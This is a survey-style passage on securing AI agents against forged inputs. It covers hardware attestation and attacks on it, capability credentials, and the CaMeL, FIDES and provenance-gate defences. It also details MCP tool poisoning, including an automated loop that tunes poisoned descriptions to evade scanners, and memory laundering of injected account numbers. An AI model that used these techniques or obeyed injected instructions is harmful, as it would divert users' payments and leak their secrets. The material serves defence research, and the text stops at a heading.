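In Nguyen and Husain's system, a computer reports which model it is running, and a compromised computer could report the approved model while running another. Hardware attestation has the processor make the report instead. It is part of confidential computing, which lets customers run software on a rented server without having to trust the company that operates it. The usual sequence has four steps:

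1. As a protected program starts, the processor's security hardware computes a hash of the software, known as a measurement.
2. Whoever wants to check the program sends it a random number, which shows that the answer isn't an old recording.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The checker verifies the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with the approved value.

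*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to agents, so a user can confirm, without inspecting the machine, that a program is running unmodified. Large models also need a graphics processor, which must produce its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an Intel and Nvidia set-up in which the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the chain of reports is verified. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), goes further and produces a report covering the agent's code, model, policy, input and result.

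A customer of such a service can know that the approved model ran with the approved prompt and produced this output from this input. That is valuable when a provider might quietly substitute a cheaper model. But the report does not show that the input was genuine or the output safe, so it would still be accurate if a forged email led to a payment to a thief. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the report's strength also depends on how well the protected environment works, on an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and on the chip maker.

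### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers broke several of these systems in 2025 and 2026, and most of the attacks defeat one of the four conditions.

AMD's processors illustrate the first, that the attacker must not be able to write the anchor. AMD derives its signing keys from a secret seed inside each chip. In simplified form, firmware version v receives the seed after 255 − v rounds of hashing:

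Sᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(seed)

Hashing works in only one direction, so someone who breaks version 3 can compute the secrets for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. An attacker therefore can't use old, vulnerable firmware to impersonate the latest version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the seed from the first generation of chips with this design. Anyone who has the seed can compute the secret for any version and sign a report stating that the machine is fully up to date.

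In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, an attack that works on a recent AMD chip without stealing a key. The team's own account, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes how the attacker diverts some of the security processor's memory traffic to another device during start-up, which leaves critical protections unset. The team could then copy a harmless program's measurement into a malicious one, and the chip signed a report describing the harmless program. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor, which manages its virtual machines. AMD planned to give server makers the full fix in December.

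*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device, built from $159 worth of parts, that sits between a server and its memory and drops chosen writes. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption cannot show whether data is current. On Intel's system, the team used this to give a program with a backdoor the measurement of a legitimate one.

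In July 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar's team reported a flaw in confidential computing's remote attestation: the server's attestation report isn't tied firmly enough to the connection. A customer's software can therefore check a genuine, unmodified server and then send its secrets to a different, compromised machine. The team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

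How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. DDRop requires brief physical access to the server, and Intel (2025) had already ruled similar attacks out of scope when researchers published Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect against the cloud provider itself, whose technicians can reach the machine. Their objection is reasonable if a company uses attestation because it distrusts the provider. But someone who forges a supplier's email usually has no access to the server, and a company that runs its agent on a machine it trusts gains little from attestation, so it loses little when attestation fails.

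### When agents advertise their own abilities

The paying agent may also hire other agents, for instance to check an invoice against a contract. The descriptions providers publish through protocols such as MCP have no field for an agent's accuracy.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares agents' advertised capabilities to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and so the price. Likewise, an agent provider that spends money on a better model and careful testing publishes the same description as one that spends nothing. Callers can't see the difference, so the spending earns no return and providers have a reason to stop. Mittal doesn't assume that anyone is lying, since a weak agent may describe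 itself as capable without any intent to deceive.

The remedy is a costly signal like the degree in Spence's model, in this case a credential that weak providers find more expensive to get. Let g be what a provider gains when callers take it for a reliable one, k what the credential costs a reliable provider, and c the extra cost for an unreliable one. The credential separates the two groups when

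k ≤ g and k + c > g

so that reliable providers find it worth buying and unreliable ones don't. Mittal illustrates this with a simulation of providers that are right either 55% or 92% of the time. Without credentials, nearly all of them end up at 55%, and a chain of five such agents gets the right final answer about 5% of the time. No language model took part, so the simulation only shows what follows from the assumptions.

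Mittal's proposed credential is a signed test transcript. An independent attester runs a public benchmark on the agent, with a stated random seed, and publishes the full record so that anyone can run it again. There is an obvious objection, which Mittal raises too. Callers who couldn't trust the agent now have to trust the attester, and a provider can bribe an attester. Mittal replies in three parts:

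1. The attester works like a notary, whose record other people can check. Certificate Transparency did something similar for the web, where public logs exposed bad certificates without making the companies that issue them any more honest.
2. Attesters only save callers work. A caller who trusts none of them can still set an agent problems with known answers, which is slower and costs more.
3. Cheating can be expensive. An attester can post a bond that it forfeits if a repeat test shows inflated results, and callers can stop listening to attesters whose ratings don't match their own experience.

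Mittal concedes that collusion is still advantageous until callers have seen enough results to notice it. Repeating a test costs money, and a transcript can be genuine even if the attester chose tests that suited the agent. Callers still have to trust an authority for abilities that nobody can test reproducibly.

The first part of the reply has another weakness. A benchmark has to be public for others to repeat it, but a provider can train its agent on a public benchmark, which reduces the extra cost c that the scheme depends on. An attester could keep the questions private until after the test, then publish them and write new ones for the next test, but this would cost more.

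The scheme also protects against incompetence better than against theft, because a hostile agent can earn a credential legitimately, just as it can earn a good reputation.

### Why copies are not witnesses

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. Signatures alone don't prevent this. In Nguyen and Husain's system, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, and anyone can generate a thousand keys in seconds. Certificates limit the number of identities, because an organisation has to vouch for each key. An attacker who runs or compromises an organisation can still certify as many agents as it likes, so counting organisations is safer than counting agents. Mittal lists Sybil identities and agents that vouch for one another among the problems that the proposed trust layer doesn't fully solve.

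Some arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of giving the attacker's account number. If two sources are independent, the chance that both give it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second merely copies the first, the chance is still 5%, and it stays at 5% with ten copies or a thousand. Partial copying does a lot of damage too. If the second source copies the first one time in five and is otherwise independent, the chance is

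0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 1.2%

which is nearly five times the figure for independent sources.

Louck's example of two independent sources is a company's own registry and a confirmation from the bank, as opposed to two copies of the same web page. But if a clerk updated the registry from the supplier's email, the registry and the email are only one independent source, however different they look to the agent. To count independent sources correctly, the runtime needs to know where the number in each one came from.

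Asking several AI agents has the same problem, even when all of them are honest. Mittal points out that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. So if five such agents read the same forged email and agree that it looks genuine, their agreement may add very little to the opinion of one.

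## Tool calls: tracking where each argument came from

When the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier, the model writes a tool call containing an account number. A gate can block numbers that came from an email only if the runtime has recorded where each number came from, because the digits don't show it. In an ordinary agent, anything in the context may have influenced the call, so under Denning's rule a single untrusted email makes every later call untrusted. A gate that blocks untrusted calls would then stop the agent from acting once it has read such an email, which would make it of little use to a company. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents as programs that handle labelled data, notes that an ordinary tool-calling agent would always fail this kind of check in the paper's email example.

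One solution is the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and doesn't see untrusted text, while another reads untrusted text and can't call tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems that implement the pattern, CaMeL and FIDES.

### CaMeL: plan first, then read

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

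1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan for it, as a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has read nothing from outside.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
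4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call. The policy is a small function that a developer has written in advance.

For the supplier's invoice, the plan and the interpreter's records might look like this:

| Step in the plan | Value | Recorded sources |
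|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's latest invoice | The text of an email | Outside email |
| Extract the amount due | 4,800 | Outside email, through the quarantined model |
| Extract the account number | 4471 | Outside email, through the quarantined model |
| Pay the amount to the account | None yet | The policy checks both arguments |

A forged email can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model finished writing the plan before anyone opened the email. The forger can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, and then only the policy can stop the payment. If the policy requires the payee to come from the owner or the company's supplier file, the interpreter refuses the payment. If the plan instead looked up the account in the supplier file, the money would go to the account on file regardless of the email's contents.

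Requiring a trusted amount is harder, because invoices normally arrive from outside. The agent could then not pay any emailed invoice unattended, so a company might accept emailed amounts below some limit. Choices like this determine what CaMeL protects. In the example in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the policy allows the message because it requires only the subject and body to be trusted. That policy is sensible for answering email, but if it were applied to payments, someone who forged an invoice could choose who gets paid.

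CaMeL doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a company can use it with a model it rents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't stop the agent from sending company secrets in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when it reaches it, and by then the agent may have done half the job. CaMeLoT, an extension that Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, with sources marked, and tests the map against rules such as

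AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so this rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, which the privileged model uses to repair the plan, perhaps by adding an approval step. CaMeLoT assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL's own checks still handle facts that emerge only while the plan is running.

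### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the planner

Many tasks don't fit a plan written in advance. If the owner says "deal with whatever the accountant asked for", nobody can choose the tools before reading the accountant's message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planning model works step by step and sees some results as they arrive.

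FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and combining data follows Denning's rule. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and anything made from two items may go only to people on both lists:

{A, B, C} combined with {B, C, D} gives {B, C}

For example, if the owner and the accountant may read a bank statement, and the owner and the supplier may read a contract, only the owner may read a summary of both.

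When a tool returns something less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the context stays trusted, and so does the choice of the next tool. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. For example, a developer can require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow its body to quote an untrusted web page.

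When the planner needs to know what the envelope contains, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so neither can carry an injected instruction. FIDES includes the form of the answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text and still refuse free text.

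Even a yes-or-no answer can do a lot of damage if the question is badly chosen. Asking whether an email contains an invoice is fairly harmless, but asking whether a new account is genuine lets the forger influence the one answer that matters.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated workplaces. They used GPT-4o and the fixed attack that had worked best against that model. The four workplace columns show the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

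| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text reduced successful attacks from 152 to 21. The best earlier defence in the comparison, which removes tools the task doesn't need, allowed 20. The policy checks stopped the remaining 21, but they cut the basic agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%, because one untrusted item in its context was enough to block most consequential actions. FIDES raised the average to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, and in travel it completed 68% of tasks instead of 41%. Both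 models are old, and much of FIDES's loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, so a current model would probably do better.

A better model wouldn't complete every task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and Costa and colleagues intended their policy to block the resulting transactions. Paying an emailed invoice is very similar to these tasks.

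Rewording an email doesn't change its label, so an adaptive attacker could raise the zero in the table only by finding data with the wrong label or a harmful action that the policy permits. But labelling was easy in the test because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

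The finding of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers reclassified them after reading each case. They excluded attacks that change only the text of a result, such as an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

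### An approval that fits one payment

Suppliers sometimes change banks, and they usually announce it by email. If the policy refuses every account number that came from outside, the company needs a way to accept genuine ones. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a gate at which the owner can approve one exact action.

Maloyan and Namiot designed their check for agents that run all day under their owner's identity. In their main example, an attacker emails the agent a tip about a daily health check, containing a web address, and the agent saves a note. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up "that daily health-check", and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. The runtime treats the job as the owner's instruction. The agent software OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers and a security warning, so Maloyan and Namiot gave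 a model the owner's request and the note, wrapped in the same way. The model scheduled the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These are tiny tests of one unnamed model, but they are a reason to put the check outside the model.

The gate first works out the sources of every item:

sources of f(b₁, …, bₙ) = sources of b₁ ∪ … ∪ sources of bₙ

Anything the agent makes from other items is labeled with all of their sources. This is Denning's rule with a list of sources instead of a single security level. Each source is recorded as a channel, a person and a device. The owner decides which pairs of person and device to trust, rather than trusting whole channels, because a trusted channel such as a group chat can also carry messages from strangers. The text of a tool call is labeled with the sources of everything that has been in the model's context during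 the session.

If every source is trusted, the gate lets the action through. Otherwise it looks for an approval that matches the action's hash:

digest = H(kind of action, inputs, arguments, target, owner's device)

The runtime fills in default values and puts the call in a standard format before computing the digest, so two ways of writing the same payment produce the same digest. The owner approves the call on a separate device. The approval contains the digest, an expiry time and a nonce (a random number that the runtime accepts only once). It travels over a hardware-protected channel that the model cannot write to.

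Suppose the agent rewrites the email as a neutral note, "supplier details updated", before preparing the payment, as the sender hoped. The outside sender is still among the sources, so the gate stops the payment and refers it to the owner.

Suppose the owner has approved a payment of £4,800 to account 1182, and a hostile message leads the agent to change the payee to 4471. Changing the payee changes the digest, so the approval no longer matches. If the attacker instead gets the agent to repeat the approved payment to 1182, the digest could match, but the runtime has already used up the nonce.

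The digest also covers the list of inputs, so as the formula is written, the approval would lapse if the agent read anything new before the payment went out. This is safe but could be inconvenient for an agent that reads messages all day.

None of this helps if the owner approves a payment to 4471 because the email was convincing. Maloyan and Namiot recognise that a harmful action can look harmless on the owner's device. They propose showing the owner everything the digest covers, and accept that people will sometimes misread a long request. That risk presumably grows with the number of approvals.

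They also prove that every action the gate releases either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval for exactly that action. The proof depends on seven conditions, which the runtime has to meet:

| Condition | What has to be true | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints | A program could act without reaching the gate |
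| Tag | The runtime sets the source on arrival, and the model can't edit it | An email could pass as the owner's message |
| Causal | The runtime can list everything that influenced the action, or refuses it | An unlisted input could bring in the attacker's account |
| Channel | Approvals arrive only over the protected channel | The agent could approve its own payment |
| Grant authentication | The runtime verifies who issued each approval | An attacker could forge one |
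| Nonce | The record of used approvals is permanent and has no duplicates | An old approval could work twice |
| Hash | Nobody can find two actions with the same digest | Approval of one payment could release another |

Most of these are ordinary engineering requirements, but complete mediation is difficult in an agent that can write and run its own programs. Maloyan and Namiot say such an agent also needs a sandbox, because the gate can't check an action that never reaches it. Their software includes the decision rule and connects five of the ten checkpoints, but only for scheduled jobs. It passes 42 tests, partly on simulated components. They had not measured how often attacks succeed against the gate, and planned to do so with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks.

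### Tools that describe themselves

A planning model that never sees an email still has to read the descriptions of its tools. Costa and colleagues assume these descriptions are trustworthy, but under MCP each tool's publisher writes them, so they are another self-generated signal. In tool poisoning, the publisher puts instructions for the model in a description. For example, the company might install a free currency converter whose publisher claims in the description that the agent must complete another step before making any payment.

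A poisoned tool description could also get around the source records. In CaMeLoT, a value that the privileged model writes directly into its plan counts as trusted. If the model copied an account number out of a poisoned description, the number would reach the policy check marked as trusted. Maloyan and Namiot track the sources of tool descriptions, among other inputs, and require any tool server installation to pass the gate. But they also label material that the owner installed as the owner's own, so a poisoned tool installed in good faith could be given the same trust as the owner.

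The poisoned tool doesn't even have to run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, automated a form of the attack in which one tool's description leads the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool. Monitoring the poisoned tool would reveal nothing, because the agent never calls it. Their system improves the description in a loop:

1. An attacking model writes five versions of the description.
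2. A detector model says whether each version looks malicious, and why.
3. Another model receives each version along with some typical requests, to see whether it calls the target tool.
4. The attacking model gets the scores and the detector's reasons, and revises the best version. By default the loop runs for three rounds.

Li and colleagues compared the results with those from hand-written descriptions on 548 cases built from real MCP servers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate rose from 48.2% to 84.2%, the highest of the 12 model settings. On DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed, at 66.7% against 66.0%, and on Qwen3-8B without reasoning the attack succeeded only 7.4% of the time. Turning on reasoning made the Qwen3 models much more vulnerable, raising the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version from 28.8% to 69.9%.

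The optimised descriptions also evaded scanners more often than the hand-written ones. With o1-mini as the judge, one scanner flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the optimised ones, and 0.3% with a different model as judge. A stricter scanner using o1-mini flagged 77.4% of the hand-written descriptions and 31.4% of the optimised ones. The attacking system was trained against a small detector of its own, so its evasion carried over to scanners it hadn't trained against. Li and colleagues found that stronger detector models still caught more of the descriptions. They ran each setting once, and all the models are old.

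### Twelve frameworks and no deliberate defence

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that connects the model to its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) investigated whether frameworks offer any protection. They tested 12 set-ups, including one that connected directly to the model without a framework, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The agent had a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, and the researchers recorded the agent's tool calls and any traffic reaching the attacker's address.

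The attack succeeded in 2,113 cases, or 22.9% of those left after excluding errors and combinations that couldn't run. In 255 of the successful cases, the secret reached the attacker. In another 487, the agent contacted the attacker's address without sending the secret, and in the remaining 1,371 it made a hostile tool call that produced no traffic. Most of those 1,371 calls went to the malicious server's imitation tools, which only recorded them, so a real attacker would probably have obtained the secret in more than 255 cases.

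Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to tool poisoning:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing request.
- Pydantic AI had 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios copied a legitimate tool's name.
- smolagents had 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to get around training that assumes a more formal description.

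The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten cases, but in four of those it identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the hostile call anyway. Fable 5's figure leaves out runs that its provider's content filter stopped, and counting them all as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%.

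These July 2026 results are encouraging for the newest models, but the tests used fixed attacks based on published techniques that may have been in the models' training data. Li and colleagues' loop shows how an attacker could go further, although nobody ran it against these models.

Shaikh and Montaruli also built the kind of scanner that security guides recommend, which looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained ordinary advice to use a related tool instead. In the scenarios it missed, the instructions were placed outside the description, phrased as company policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters.

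The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the application should review tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that developers should connect only to servers they trust. That is a normal rule for software, since a company that installs a hostile program has a problem with or without AI. But someone who installs a currency converter probably doesn't expect its description to influence the payment tool.

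### Signed descriptions and fixed permissions

A publisher can also offer a harmless tool, wait for the company to approve it, and change the description a month later. MCP doesn't require descriptions to stay the same, and none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new description with the old one. The basic remedy is to store a hash of the description at approval and refuse the tool if the hash changes.

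Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, add the publisher's signature. For each tool t, the server publishes a record:

record(t) = Sign(H(definition) ∥ version ∥ time ∥ H(dependencies))

A tool's definition includes its description and expected arguments, and its dependencies are the other software it relies on. Before every call, the runtime verifies the signature, compares the definition's hash with the one the company approved, and compares the dependencies with a list of known good ones. It also checks that the version number hasn't gone backwards, so that a server can't return to an older, vulnerable release. Acharya and Gupta estimate that these checks would add less than two milliseconds per call, but they haven't built the system.

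The record exposes changes to an approved definition and servers that pretend to be someone else's. It does not detect a description that was already poisoned when the company approved it, or a change to a server's code that leaves the description the same. It also does not cover the results a tool returns.

A fixed permission table limits the damage without judging descriptions. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proposes one such design, AttestMCP. The runtime writes the table at the start of each session, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each row names the session, a tool and the arguments the agent may use with it. The model can't add rows, so an injected instruction can't lead to a call that the table doesn't allow.

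AttestMCP also tags each call with a keyed hash:

tag = HMAC(session key, session ∥ tool ∥ H(arguments))

A compromised server doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a call from the agent or another server. Two identical calls in one session would have the same tag, so a separate component uses timestamps and nonces to stop replays. Maloyan states that the tag doesn't record why the agent made a call, so only the table can stop a payment prompted by a forged email.

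Maloyan combined AttestMCP with an isolated environment for running code and four smaller protections, and tested them together on 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The average attack success rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4%, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the table.

For the supplier's invoice, whether the payment to the thief goes through depends on how narrowly the table restricts payments. A row that lets the agent pay any account up to £5,000 allows the £4,800 payment. If the row lists only the accounts in the company's supplier file, the runtime blocks payment to 4471 without checking where the number came from. It would also block payment to the supplier's real new account until someone updated the file and started a new session.

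## How an untrusted origin gets lost in the agent's own notes

A gate that checks where account 4471 came from can work only if the record of its origin survives the three weeks between the forged email and the payment, during which the agent rewrites and merges its notes. Researchers disagree about whether the record can survive that. Some want the runtime to trace each note back to the entries it came from, an approach called lineage. Louck argues that the agent's ordinary work gives an attacker several ways to break the link between a note and those entries.

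### Three routes for account 4471

Laundering is any step that makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source. Louck describes three kinds, and any of them could lead to a payment to the forged account.

The simplest is the agent's own summary. A note that the supplier's account is 4471 gives no hint that an outsider supplied the number.

A trusted tool can also hide the origin of the attacker's text by repeating it. Suppose the agent sends the email's attachment to the company's document converter, which returns a table containing account 4471. If the runtime labels the table by the tool that produced it, the number appears to come from a trusted program.

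An attacker can also fake agreement by sending an invoice, a letter and a link to a web page that all list the same account number. A system that trusts a number once it appears in several entries will trust 4471, even though every entry came from the same attacker.

### What consolidation does without an attacker

Memory software often loses the source of a claim even when no one is attacking it. Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a conversation with a passing remark that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. In all ten trials, both products stored her new status as a plain fact, while a control system that kept the original wording never did.

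In another of Kwon's tests, the remark was true when someone made it, but Alice later lost the role. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted nothing it shouldn't have. When the correction came in a session that never reached the memory, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Kwon recommends storing remarks as tentatively as people made them, but concedes that this doesn't stop an attacker who writes a confident lie.

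Zhan and colleagues measured the loss on a larger scale by testing seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing products, with each of seven models. They counted how often a fact the user had never endorsed became a memory that implied more authority than its source had. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the 350 facts.

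On average, 17.8% of the unendorsed facts gained authority. The models stored only 26% of these facts, so about two-thirds of the stored ones (17.8/26.0) had lost the limits on their use. The share of all unendorsed facts that gained authority was lower for GPT-5.5 (5.2%) than for Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.4%), partly because GPT-5.5 stored far fewer of them.

Better instructions help a lot. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep each fact, the models stored 83.5% of them and gave too much authority to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source of each fact, how certain the source was and whether the user had endorsed it cut the second figure to 9.9%, which is still high for an agent that makes payments. The added instruction barely changed how many facts the models stored.

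A low rate of successful attacks can hide this damage. In one test in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), poisoned memories led to an unauthorised action in only 8.3% of cases. But 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something close to a confirmation. An agent might have acted on them with a different model or request.

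The source is also hard to recover afterwards. Xu and colleagues filtered finished summaries for signs of outside origin, and the attack success rate was 86.7% with or without the filter. They also asked a model to identify each memory's source. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks. Most of the models that wrote the memories were small and are now old, but a better model can't recover a source that is no longer in the text.

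Ordinary software bugs can have the same effect. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting agent memory into a product, describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list, including a tag another team relied on. A separate bug counted a supporting entry twice whenever the model repeated its number, creating false agreement without an attacker. The developers now test that the total support is the same before and after every merge.

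### Louck's definition and theorem

Louck ranks authority in three levels, with untrusted content lowest, the agent's own writing above it and trusted sources at the top. A defence D assigns each memory item x a level D(x). Let t be any series of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t,

D(t(x)) > D(x)

even though nobody entitled to raise the item's authority agreed to it. If a defence ranks the supplier's email as untrusted and the agent's summary of it as the agent's own knowledge, the defence is malleable.

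Louck's insufficiency theorem applies to any gate that bases its decision on an item's content or on a derivation record that depends on that content. Under the theorem, every such gate is malleable and can reach a state in which an untrusted item authorises a consequential action.

The reasoning is easiest to see for content. Suppose a gate blocks the forged email x but allows an honest note y, which gives a supplier's account in one plain sentence. If the agent can summarise x into a sentence just like y, a gate that looks only at the sentence has to treat them alike:

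D(t(x)) = D(y) > D(x)

As with Sharma's theorem about filters, a gate that allows nothing is the exception.

To check the theorem, Louck described the memory system in TLA+, a formal language for specifying system behavior, and used a program to explore every state the model could reach. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a rule requiring two independent sources for corroboration. The program found a three-step failure in which the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.

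The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that paraphrasing can change both an item's text and its derivation record. Agents paraphrase all the time, so the assumption clearly holds for the text. It is less clearly true of the derivation record, because a runtime can log which entries were in the context when the agent wrote a note, regardless of how the note is worded.

### How the other defences did in Louck's benchmark

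Louck tested several kinds of gate with eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Chat. The tasks involved payments, purchases, settings changes and sending data. Each route had 192 attempts without a defence, 24 per model. The percentages in the table are attack success rates.

| Gate | Poisoned entry used directly | Agent's summary | Trusted tool repeats it | Fake agreement | Average of the three laundering routes |
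|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 74% | 68% | 61% | 68% |
| Content scoring | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | 68% |
| Lineage | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | 47% |
| Session-level tracking | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | 68% |

Each gate either stopped a route completely or made no difference to it. The 47% for lineage is the average across the three routes, (74 + 68 + 0)/3, with fake agreement cut to zero and the other two unchanged. So these percentages reflect how often the models attempted the attacker's action, and are a poor measure of how close a gate came to stopping it. Louck's own design, which fixes an entry's authority by its origin, let none of the attacks through.

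Louck also wrote the rules for the competing gates, and those rules largely determine the results. The content scorer approves a value if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree on it, so fake agreement beats it by definition. The lineage gate has error-free links, but Louck assumes that summarising breaks them and that an entry with no clear link counts as trusted. The session-level gate, which stands in for CaMeL and FIDES, treats everything in memory as clean, so it can't stop poisoned memory, laundered or not. A company that used CaMeL or FIDES with a long-term memory could label whatever it retrieved from that memory as untrusted.

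That last assumption is harsh but plausible. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to FIDES's labels when one session saves a document and the next retrieves it. The label disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. FIDES was not designed to carry labels between sessions, so this is a gap in its coverage rather than a flaw in how it tracks data.

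A more informative test by Louck used a real content judge, a language model that rated each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. Louck varied the score at which the gate blocked an action. The test used three models, 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 | Laundered attacks that succeeded, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
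| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | All 27 | 21 |
| 100 | All 27 | 45 |

No threshold both stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Still, the judge did much better than the content scorer in the main benchmark. At a threshold of 75, it blocked more than half of the attacks that succeeded at a threshold of 100, without blocking any legitimate action. Nobody had tuned the attacks against this judge, though. Its quality also depends on the model. In a separate test with eight models, the judge built on GPT-5 Chat flagged nothing.

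### The case for lineage

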